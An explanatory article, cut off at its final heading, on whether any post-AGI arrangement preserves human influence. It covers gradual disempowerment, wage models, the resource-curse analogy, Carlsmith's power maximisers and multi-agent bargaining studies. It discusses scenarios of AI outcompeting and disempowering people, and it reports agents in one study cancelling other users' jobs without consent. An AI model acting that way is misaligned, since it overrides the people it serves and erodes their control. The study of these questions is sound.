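# Post-AGI civilizational equilibria: whether any stable arrangement preserves human influence

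## The question, and why human influence may depend on being needed

A post-AGI civilizational equilibrium is a lasting arrangement of the economy, the state and culture in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically important work that people can do. Such an arrangement lasts either because no one able to change it gains by doing so or because it recovers after a disturbance. The question is whether any such arrangement would leave people with influence, meaning the ability to command resources and to affect what economies, states and cultures do. People could live very well without influence, like a ward whose generous guardian makes all the decisions.

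*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave the question its present form in January 2025. It argued that people could lose their influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Four of its six authors, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud, organised a first workshop on the subject that July (Schaeffer, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, 2025). Their call for participants, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable.

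"Alignment" usually means that an AI does what its makers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so a market or a government is aligned to the extent that it does what people want of it. They claim only that something currently keeps institutions roughly in line with human wishes, not that today's institutions are just.

The organisers assume that advanced AI will prove controllable or alignable, which critics dispute, in order to isolate a problem about institutions. Suppose every AI does exactly what its owner asks. A retailer's system picks the suppliers, a ministry's system drafts the rules, and a studio's system writes the songs. After some decades, people might still find that they no longer direct any of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their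 influence. People could remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, though not automatically or in every case. They attribute this to two kinds of human control. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, shopping, striking or joining a boycott, and implicitly, because nothing large gets done without human labour and thought. For example, farmers, hauliers and baristas don't have to care about a customer to bring her coffee. They do it mostly for their own pay, and she can afford the coffee because somebody pays for her work too. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

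AGI would weaken people's leverage as both workers and consumers. A union has little leverage when the employer can rent a substitute, and a boycott by people without incomes costs a company nothing. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to harder work, but AGI by definition could do that work too.

Competition makes it hard for people to refuse to hand over the work. A firm that makes a person approve each decision runs slower than a rival that does not. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing. Employers of people also pay social contributions and follow safety rules that have few counterparts for machines. Students and firms that expect automation stop investing in the skills it would replace, which speeds it up. States face the same pressure from other states. *Who's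 in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the process would begin before any machine works alone, because people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win on efficiency even as their output drifts away from human values.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technical progress and gradual human disempowerment as assumptions that scenarios of this type share. The assumption of uninterrupted progress is worth questioning, because if a slump or a political breakdown stopped progress halfway, institutions would still need people for whatever the machines could not do.

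### The economy

In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues treat the two as parts of one loop, in which people earn by producing and then spend what they earn, so most of what firms make depends on what people want. If wages disappeared, consumer spending would shrink too, unless income were redistributed on an unprecedented scale.

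*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a formal model to examine whether the wages would disappear. The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Machines can do every task below a threshold, only people can do the rest, and the threshold rises over time. Output requires all the tasks, and extra effort on one only partly makes up for missing effort on another.

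Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital and L the supply of labour, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. At first, firms put capital on the automated tasks and people on the others, so each automated task gets K/Φ and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ). As long as each human task gets less than each automated task, labour is the bottleneck and earns more than capital. In the model, this premium disappears when Φ reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point, the human-only tasks can't usefully absorb everyone, so some people work on tasks that machines also do, and every wage falls to what the equivalent capital earns. With nine units of capital to one of labour, the premium disappears at 90 per cent automation, when machines still can't do a tenth of all tasks.

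This is why wages can collapse before automation is complete. But early automation also raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, and capital accumulation delays the crossing point. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between these opposing forces. In their simulations, wages eventually fall both when full automation arrives within twenty years and when it arrives within five. In the five-year case, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages start falling in year 3, although output grows about ten times as fast as it would under business as usual. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified curve of the same shape, with wages rising and then falling before all tasks are automated.

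The curve depends on the model's assumptions, which readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* can easily miss. In the same model, wages rise forever if the supply of hard tasks never runs out and enough of them are far beyond what machines can do. In another simulation, a burst of automation sharply lowers wages, but they recover as capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh also find that if societies reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything.

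*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, adds that people may keep well-paid work even if they are worse than AI at every task, so long as AI is put to more valuable uses. This argument fails if AI and human life compete for the same scarce inputs. Nobody knows which of these cases describes the real economy. But AGI as defined above rules out the endless supply of hard tasks, so the optimistic cases must depend on human-only jobs or on AI being fully occupied with more valuable work.

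Wages are not the only source of income, and Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on dividends and public payments in a booming economy while AI systems make most investment decisions and most new construction serves AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls something close to this a "Hollow Economy" and treats it as an equilibrium that markets drift towards unless institutions prevent it. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For instance, AI-run firms might outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford food and housing, even though the economy looks rich by every usual measure.

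Goldstein and Salib doubt that even the relative version would follow. They argue that a state can redistribute any share of wealth it likes, and that people with money to spend remain the main customers, so their wants still shape production no matter who does the producing. That seems right, but only as long as the state keeps paying.

### The state

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out decisions as officials. Each need gives people some influence over the state. A ruler who ruins the taxpayers runs short of money. Troops can refuse to fire on a crowd, especially if their relatives are in it, and a clerk can apply a harsh rule gently. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could meet all three needs: AI profits could provide revenue, automated surveillance and weapons could replace soldiers and police, and software could draft, interpret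 and enforce the law. Elections might continue even as politicians rely on AI for advice on what the law is and how it should change.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and votes were a credible form of compensation. Industrialists' need for educated workers may have helped too, though schooling took decades to pay off and no single factory owner captured much of the gain. There is less evidence that rulers gave way out of fear of armed citizens, and gun ownership correlates little with democracy across countries.

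### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and they treat it as an evolutionary process in which ideas compete to spread. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and currencies do. Others exploit human weaknesses. Until now even the worst ideas have needed people to spread them, which limited the damage, because a creed that wrecked the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas, an idea could thrive without keeping any human community healthy. AI could also search for addictive or polarising material much faster than people can learn to resist it.

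The paper's early example is "Sydney", the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was small. Sydney is also weak evidence for a culture that doesn't need humans to carry it, because it spread mostly through people sharing the transcripts. The argument about such a culture is the most speculative part of the paper.

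### Why the systems may not correct one another

States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same channels. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same to weaken rules that might slow them down, and they would have more money for it as the replacement went on. The other two systems might not be healthy enough to resist, because the incentive to replace people operates in all three at once.

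Using one system to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere, as when redistribution leaves citizens dependent on the state. Lucan Way made a related argument about Russia at a Stanford seminar in February 2026. According to CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (2026), economic dependence weakens opposition parties, civil society and independent business.

Institutions do sometimes correct themselves. Goldstein and Salib point to the welfare state, which democracies built after Marx had predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis, and to the break-up of Standard Oil. But workers were indispensable throughout that period, so we can't tell from these examples whether institutions corrected themselves because they were democratic or because they could not function without the people who were complaining.

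### From "no longer needed" to "no longer served"

The argument's weakest step is the inference that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* can answer that these democracies still depend on everyone of working age. Even so, the example shows that institutions can treat a large group well for a long time while having little need for its work.

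There is also a theoretical reason to expect democracy to outlast the conditions that produced it. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the poor can threaten revolt and the rich can offer redistribution to prevent it. The offer is not credible because the rich will stop paying once the threat fades. Extending the vote solves this problem because taking it back requires broad consent or a coup. On this view, the vote exists to protect people after they lose their bargaining power.

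The weak point is the possibility of a coup, which needs obedient soldiers, because AI soldiers could be built to follow orders. Goldstein and Salib respond that cheap new weapons may make citizens more dangerous to rulers, and that AIs with their own goals may come into conflict with those rulers and want redistribution themselves. The first is possible but hardly reassuring. The second conflicts with the working assumption that AIs reliably follow instructions, since such AIs would not bargain with the people instructing them.

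Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of this idea. In 1970, Hossein Mahdavy wrote about "rentier states", whose governments rely largely on payments from abroad, chiefly oil money. Later scholars condensed the idea into "no representation without taxation", as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. A government that does not tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that relies on AI profits to behave similarly.

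If the mechanism is real, governments should become more responsive as the oil runs down. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count somewhat overstates the effect, because democracy was also spreading elsewhere in those decades. Relative to the trend among oil producers, scores on a standard democracy index rose by about 9 percentage points within fifteen years. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for those that peaked earlier. This difference fits the theory, because most exporters collected the bulk of the money only after they nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Protests and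 electoral competition also increased after the peak, while government revenue fell.

Other political scientists are much less convinced. Smith and Waldner argue that the evidence for the curse comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and disappears once one corrects for the survival of small oil principalities there. The United States and Canada grew rich on natural resources and stayed democratic, oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia democratised while they were major oil producers. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that the field still has no consensus on whether the curse exists, though they see substantial evidence that oil stabilises existing authoritarian regimes.

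Much seems to depend on where a country starts. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares twelve countries that experienced oil shocks with similar countries that did not. Most of the twelve became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied Brazil, where a fixed formula distributes offshore oil royalties to municipalities based on location, population and the price of oil. This is a cleaner experiment because local politicians have no say in the amount. Across about 950 municipalities, the windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. Mayors there hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns, so they were paying for votes and still needed voters.

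Applied to AI, this is encouraging for established democracies and discouraging for everyone else. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of petroleum-bearing rock to separate the effect of oil from its other correlates, and found that oil impedes democracy while raising GDP per head. A bad outcome from AI might look similar, with people getting richer but having less say, which is very close to relative disempowerment.

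Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails. In the original theory, the rent comes from abroad, the state owns the source, and only a few citizens need to work on it. AI profits would arise at home and belong to private owners, who could refuse to pay tax or threaten to halt production, much as workers strike today. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could expropriate it. These two reassurances conflict, because the easier it is for a state to seize the machines, the less leverage their owners have. Spreading ownership across the population would make seizure politically risky, but only where people can still punish a government at the polls. Both reassurances therefore depend on elections continuing to constrain the government. If a government owned the dominant AI itself, a case Goldstein and Salib list but don't pursue, the country would resemble a Gulf oil state fairly closely.

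In another respect, the oil comparison understates how much AGI could reduce a government's dependence on people. Oil money replaced taxpayers but never soldiers or officials. Oil-rich autocrats spend heavily on their armed forces partly because they have to buy the army's loyalty, according to Andersen and colleagues. Norway's government has oil, strong institutions and voters, and it also has a human army and civil service. No government has yet been able to do without taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

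## Whether human values can survive competition

A government that no longer needed its people might still choose to look after them, and AI systems might keep doing what people want even if people gave nothing in return. Both would face rivals with other priorities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in "Can Goodness Compete?", a talk he gave at the July 2025 workshop and, in a longer version, to the public in San Francisco that month.

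Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Most workers today fill all three roles, because they work for their own good. AGI could separate these roles. Carlsmith expects human labour to be outcompeted almost everywhere in the long run, because humans are very unlikely to be the most efficient way to do any particular job. In a later podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, he said that talking to an economist had complicated his view of whether people could still have jobs, though he still expects their share of the work to shrink.

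But AI workers could earn money, negotiate and even fight wars for people, and then hand over the proceeds, so people would have superhuman labour to advance their values. Proposals to give everyone an AI representative, which would faithfully act for one person or group, rely on the same idea.

Pursuing good ends could still be a disadvantage, partly because engineers may find it harder to build an AI that pursues what is good than one that pursues something easy to measure, such as clicks. Alignment research could remove this technical disadvantage, but not those that come from the values themselves. Someone who refuses to lie has fewer options than someone willing to lie, however capable and obedient their AIs are. Carlsmith thinks such disadvantages best explain why gradual disempowerment remains frightening even to people who assume that alignment will succeed.

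### Waste that agreement could prevent

Some competition is negative-sum, meaning that it leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Two countries in an arms race both buy weapons with money they would rather spend on something else, and neither ends up safer. Carlsmith's larger example is a race to colonise space, in which each party uses up resources to arrive first, although all would prefer a slower and less wasteful expansion.

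Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about cases where competition produces waste that nobody wants for its own sake, because advanced technology may make it easier for rivals to bargain, make binding promises and understand one another. He concedes that this would be difficult in practice. The problem is harder when one rival likes the outcome, because the rivals then have no shared interest in avoiding it.

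### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (16 September 2019) gave a name to the hope that good values carry no built-in disadvantage. Christiano, an alignment researcher, assumed for the sake of argument that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one and gain about as much. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove that the second player in certain games has no winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

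Suppose one AI's goal is human flourishing and another's is to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of a pointless goal. Both need energy, factories and defences, and they can acquire these in exactly the same way. They differ only in what they finally do with them, so neither has a competitive advantage.

In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and may have to pass up a strategy too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano replied that the user need not pick the strategy, because it would be enough to tell the AI to acquire influence and keep that influence under the user's control. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed wise at the time.

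Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. He first called such agents "locusts", but regretted the word because it implies vermin, and suggested "power maximisers" instead. Suppose an expanding civilisation could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning up the one it is in. Someone who wanted the galaxy for people, or for paperclips, would refuse and would gladly sign a treaty against the practice. A power maximiser would burn the galaxy and have no reason to sign, because it wants to burn resources.

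Even a slight difference in growth rates compounds. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on things it values, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year. The second group holds about 29 per cent of the total after 100 years and about 1 per cent after 500. Yet its absolute wealth keeps growing, and after the first century is about 5,500 times what it was at the start. Its members suffer only relative disempowerment, as long as the richer group leaves them alone and doesn't outbid them for something they need.

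The slower group could copy its rival, reinvesting everything and putting off its pleasures until the race is over. The interviewer on ForeCast suggested that a community of "solarpunk" gardeners competing with an industrial swarm could build factories now and garden later. Carlsmith answered that the winning strategy may include things the gardeners object to, such as burning resources or exploiting workers. Postponement also makes sense only if the gardeners can eventually stop competing safely, for example because someone has claimed everything within reach and claims are easy to defend.

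It also matters whether the sacrifice happens once or every year. A group that gave away half its wealth at the start and then reinvested everything would hold a third of the total forever. Christiano similarly argued that AIs that care more than people do about the distant future might gain an advantage only once. Dai replied that even a one-off loss could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer.

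Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Moral constraints rule out lying, cheating and stealing, which a rival may be willing to do.
- People with good values may have to protect frail human bodies, which gives an enemy something to threaten.
- An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values saves the expense of making sure that they do.
- Some values may be easier to talk people into than others.
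- An agent that never stops to reflect may move faster, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards.

Carlsmith admits that his case is easier to make because he can choose the most troublesome rival from all possible value systems. A bad agent may have scruples or weak dependants of its own. Real competition might also never produce a pure power maximiser, so the assumption could be false in general but still hold against every rival that people actually meet. However, he also sees steady pressure towards power maximising, because agents that start to value money or power for its own sake may gain an edge over those that treat it as a means. Partial power maximisers could therefore cause trouble long before a pure one exists.

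Much also depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Distances in space are so great that an attacker might have to send far more resources than a defender needs to keep at home. In that case, a small, slow-growing civilisation could hold on to what it had. But the most productive structures might be the largest and easiest to hit. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence would win, but he doesn't share their confidence.

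### What a world of power maximisers would be like

People often picture the worst case as a dead universe, in which competition has stripped out any joy, beauty and consciousness beyond what the winners need to function. Carlsmith thinks this could happen, as could a world full of suffering. But he argues that people underrate what the winners would need. Unlike locusts, which don't plan ahead, or a cancer, which dies with its host, a successful power maximiser would have to build excellent spaceships and solve new problems, so it would need great intelligence and a deep understanding of the universe.

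Whether a world shaped by competition would contain anything good depends largely on consciousness. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, competition could not easily remove consciousness, and such a world would contain a great deal of experience. Nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. He is also less hopeful about love, since competition may reward cooperation among the strong but gives them little reason to be kind to the weak. The world might at least be varied, like an ecosystem in which competitors keep adopting new strategies.

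On ForeCast, Carlsmith argued that even if there are moral truths, competition could produce intelligent beings that fail to discover them. He used an analogy to mathematics. Being right about mathematics usually makes an agent more powerful, but if being wrong about one branch of it were an advantage, strong enough selection would produce brilliant agents that are wrong about that branch. He suggests that people might feel about the result much as they now feel about wild nature, which some find appalling. He concludes that unlimited competition could plausibly turn out badly enough to justify some restrictions, although the restrictions frighten him too.

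### Competition as a source of good values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at Zyphra, gave a more hopeful account in a keynote at the follow-up workshop in San Diego in December 2025. People evolved under fierce competition, so if such competition destroys every value except fitness, it is hard to explain where human values came from. Millidge's explanation is that a group whose members help one another beats the same number of loners. Affection helps to hold the group together, while anger and envy lead its members to punish cheats and to resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas that people can teach, such as honour, charity and justice.

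Millidge also doubts that competition ends with a single winner. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet there are a great many kinds. He attributes this partly to limited energy, which forces organisms to specialise, and partly to frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. He compares this to weaker parties uniting against whoever is about to take over.

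This does not happen in the growth illustration above, where the slower group grows by 9 per cent a year however small its share becomes. Suppose instead that the faster group's growth falls by one percentage point once it holds three quarters of all wealth, and falls further beyond that, perhaps because its members have begun to fight one another. Both groups would then grow by 9 per cent, and the slower one would keep a quarter of the total indefinitely. So Millidge's mechanism could preserve human values, but only if something slows the growth of competing values as they become more common. Continued diversity would not by itself guarantee that human values survive, since life as a whole has remained diverse even though most species that have ever lived are extinct.

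According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions:

- The parties have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain by trading with one another.
- Cheating is possible, and they need ways to prevent or punish it.
- They meet repeatedly and remember who behaved badly.
- They can communicate well enough to make arrangements.
- They can't calculate the best move every time, so they rely on general rules such as "thou shalt not steal".

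AIs would probably communicate and remember better than people do, which favours cooperation. The other conditions that support cooperative values are less certain to hold. One AI might become stronger than all the rest together. Two single-minded AIs, one devoted to paperclips and the other to staplers, would have less to trade than two people with many different wants. If AIs could read one another's internal states, cheating might become impossible, and the values that exist to deter cheats would then have no function. An AI with enough computing power could also work out in each case whether betrayal would benefit it.

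AIs might also copy themselves or merge. Millidge observes that ancient empires stopped growing partly because generals wanted to take the throne and officials kept tax revenue for themselves. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general, which would remove this limit on the concentration of power. He expects a single dominant mind to become more likely over time. If that mind formed by voluntary merger, though, its values would have to appeal to the minds that joined.

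### People with nothing to trade

Even if Millidge is right that AIs will develop trust, loyalty and something like friendship, they might extend these only to one another. A commenter on the published transcript compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world of only corporations would be dead. Another worried about how people have treated other animals, which could neither bargain with them nor retaliate. Someone defending the talk granted that cooperation may be a likely result of competition but need not include humans. That is a large concession, because people may not meet the first two of Millidge's conditions once AGI does all the work.

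Whether an agent cares about its partners or merely finds them useful also matters. A critic in the same discussion argued that people drop habits once they are no longer useful, as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. An AI that was kind to people because it benefited from kindness would presumably stop when the benefit ended. Human compassion does extend to some animals and to people who can offer nothing in return, so selection has produced care that doesn't depend on reciprocity at least once, but we can't tell from one example how often that happens.

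Carlsmith gives a more general reply to the argument from evolution. He imagines a small fish that creates a bigger one, which eats it. The bigger fish is glad that the process got this far and has to decide whether to create a fish bigger still. It would be foolish to do so merely because the last step went well. People can likewise be grateful for the competition that produced them and still want it to stop, or at least change, before it produces their successors.

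Carlsmith gives two reasons why market competition is less kind than it looks. Firms do compete to give customers what they want, but he argues that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them, and that they depend on laws that keep competitors from using violence. The state enforces those laws and influences how money is distributed.

### Competition between states

States also compete with one another. This has sometimes helped their citizens, as when European governments extended the vote around major wars, but technology could reverse the effect. If a new weapon or surveillance system makes harsher states stronger, the first government to adopt it gains an advantage, and its neighbours must match it or risk defeat. All of them may end up treating their citizens worse without any becoming safer.

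Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented an argument along these lines at the July 2025 workshop, based on joint work with Allan Dafoe. According to the summary in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens, and this has historical parallels. "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), an earlier paper by MacInnes, Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, discusses competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states. Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states.

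There is good historical evidence for one link in this chain, that governments respond to competitive pressure. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, because they fear attack or coercion by rivals. This finding is about the speed of adoption and doesn't show whether citizens are worse off afterwards, since beneficial technologies such as railways and vaccines also spread.

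Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied to MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread as those who use them gain ground. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell argued that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, for example when only two states are competing. The number of states might matter because two governments can watch each other closely, and each knows whom to punish for breaking an understanding. With a hundred states, there are many more strategies for selection to act on, and a ruthless state might grow strong before the others responded.

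Although a good equilibrium exists, the same two states might instead settle into a bad one, in which neither dares to treat its citizens better while the other treats them harshly. An agreement could get them out of it if both governments cared about their citizens. But a government that preferred harsh rule, much like Carlsmith's power maximiser, would have no reason to sign.

The Cold War was the closest modern equivalent to a contest between two states, and citizens on the two sides fared very differently. Both superpowers still needed their people as workers and soldiers, so their rivalry is weak evidence of how two states with AI workforces and armies would treat their citizens.

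## Arrangements proposed to keep human influence

After the July 2025 workshop, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet described an especially plausible future in which AGI arrives and human interests still matter. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), he summed up the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think this plan could work. Others would have governments share out wealth, restrict competition, or try to make more powerful minds care about people.

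### Property and AI representatives

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* responds to the claim that people would lose their economic power by pointing out that capital will still earn an income even if wages disappear. It concedes that only a small fraction of people would own that capital. An owner with a faithful AI representative wouldn't need to understand the economy to keep her place in it.

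Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended this arrangement in comments on the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong. He argued that AI would make high-quality representation very cheap, so if the strategy-stealing assumption roughly holds, people who save rather than consume could expect to keep about their initial share of wealth and influence, even without coordinating. He thought states might gain power over individuals, but that this would be a one-off shift. He also thought industry running on fusion power might give off enough heat to boil the oceans, and that anyone who stayed out of it might fall behind. Protecting people through this period would still be affordable, in his view, especially if some of them became digital minds. He was optimistic that people would stay in control, but allowed that power might be extremely unequal and the biosphere mostly destroyed.

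Duvenaud replied that races to the bottom would still be hard to avoid because competition happens at so many levels. He thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If it was easy, people might be fine, but if it was hard, they might end up with a bad outcome they had clearly foreseen. He imagined a government running a slightly superhuman AGI while factions fought over its instructions. Some would want it to pursue world peace and others the national interest, and the AGI would end up promoting the growth of one particular power structure. Greenblatt agreed that an AI with such goals could be disastrous, but said that in that case most people would not have a faithful representative.

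In another comment, Duvenaud wrote that even perfectly faithful representatives might fail to solve collective action problems. He wanted to know whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might find an agreement that ends an arms race, or cleverer ways to cheat on such an agreement.

History gives owners some reason to worry. Duvenaud pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. An important difference is that the aristocrats had no superhuman advisers. But owners with such advisers would still have to follow their advice to benefit from it, and those who spent a tenth of their returns would still fall behind rivals who reinvested everything.

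Jan Kulveit thinks AI representatives would help, but not enough. He argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that companies and states would have them too, and could pay for much stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but she might outwit them because they are still human. Kulveit expects that a cheap AI would lose to the most expensive one available. Limiting companies to AIs of the same strength wouldn't fully solve this, because a company's many AIs can share information and follow one plan, while its customers' AIs serve people who want different things. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in AI strength affect bargaining. His own group tried to study it experimentally but had to stop almost entirely for lack of money.

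He also asks where people's preferences come from. A representative that faithfully pursues its owner's wishes can't protect her if an AI-driven culture has already changed those wishes.

Kulveit concludes that people would need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. A commenter on his essay suggested that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, ban private competitors, and let the citizens' AIs debate in a kind of giant parliament. This arrangement would take away the advantage of the rich, but whoever administered the parliament would have enormous power.

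### Bargaining through AI agents

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes in much more detail what representatives might do. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose uniform rules instead. Krier thinks AI agents could make these costs tiny.

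For example, a family whose child has asthma could have its agent charge diesel lorries for using the street, and a lorry's agent would compare the charge with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, all the agents could drop their charges at once. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly, which partly answers Kulveit's worry about coordination. To discourage residents from holding out for an absurd price, Krier suggests taxing people on the price they name. For basic community decisions, the agents would cast equal votes instead of bidding.

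Bargaining can't settle who holds which rights at the start. Those rights determine whether a factory must pay residents for polluting their air or residents must pay the factory to stop. A poor farmer may also sell a valuable right cheaply because he needs cash now. Krier would start from existing law, leave changes to democratic politics, and use public money to guarantee everyone a basic agent. The state would also enforce contracts and ban certain deals, such as paying someone to make a deadly pathogen.

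But a state can break its own promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. Krier answers that public prices and automated auditing would make expropriation easier to see and more politically damaging. That helps only if citizens can still punish a government they catch, and AGI might weaken their ability to do so. The agents might also serve someone other than their users. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of the same idea, predicts that firms will design the agents and make money from them. Krier relies on competition to drive out disloyal agents.

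### How groups of agents behave today

Some evidence suggests that AI representation helps individuals. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people in three-way bargaining games. On average, players gained most when they could let an AI bargain for them.

Groups can still do badly when everyone has an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied several users who share a limited resource and whose requests conflict but leave room for sensible compromises. It compared one AI agent working for all of them with a separate agent for each user, and tested the separate agents with and without a way to message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, normally with twenty runs of each, and used up to five leading models.

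Separate agents did worse for the group than a single agent in all four settings, even when they could exchange messages. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent with messages and 7 per cent without. In another, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. When patients gave the relevant facts over several calls, the single Opus agent succeeded in 85 per cent of cases and the separate agents in 70 per cent. The gap was smaller for programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, with 92 per cent for the single agent and 81 per cent for the separate agents. When groups placed a food order or booked a trip together, the single agent honoured one member's special request about twice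 as often as separate agents did.

The failures had several causes. In larger groups, most agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as the research teams grew from four to sixteen members. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, although runs where they did so usually scored higher. In the group bookings, agents often paid before seeing another user's request.

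Paliskara and colleagues were able to fix much of this. In the computing task, adding an agent to direct the others improved results for teams of every size. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate Opus agents' overall success from about 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. In the group bookings, they reran failed episodes. With no changes, 46 per cent of the Opus reruns succeeded, and putting one agent in charge of payment did about as well. When agents were prevented from paying before they had read their messages, 73 per cent succeeded.

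These experiments measured how well groups did, not how much influence their members kept, and better models may coordinate better. They still show that giving every user a faithful agent does not guarantee a good collective result. A leader sometimes helped, but relying on leaders would bring back the concentration of power that representatives are supposed to prevent. The clinic and group-booking results are more encouraging, because a good shared rule was enough in both.

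### Redistribution

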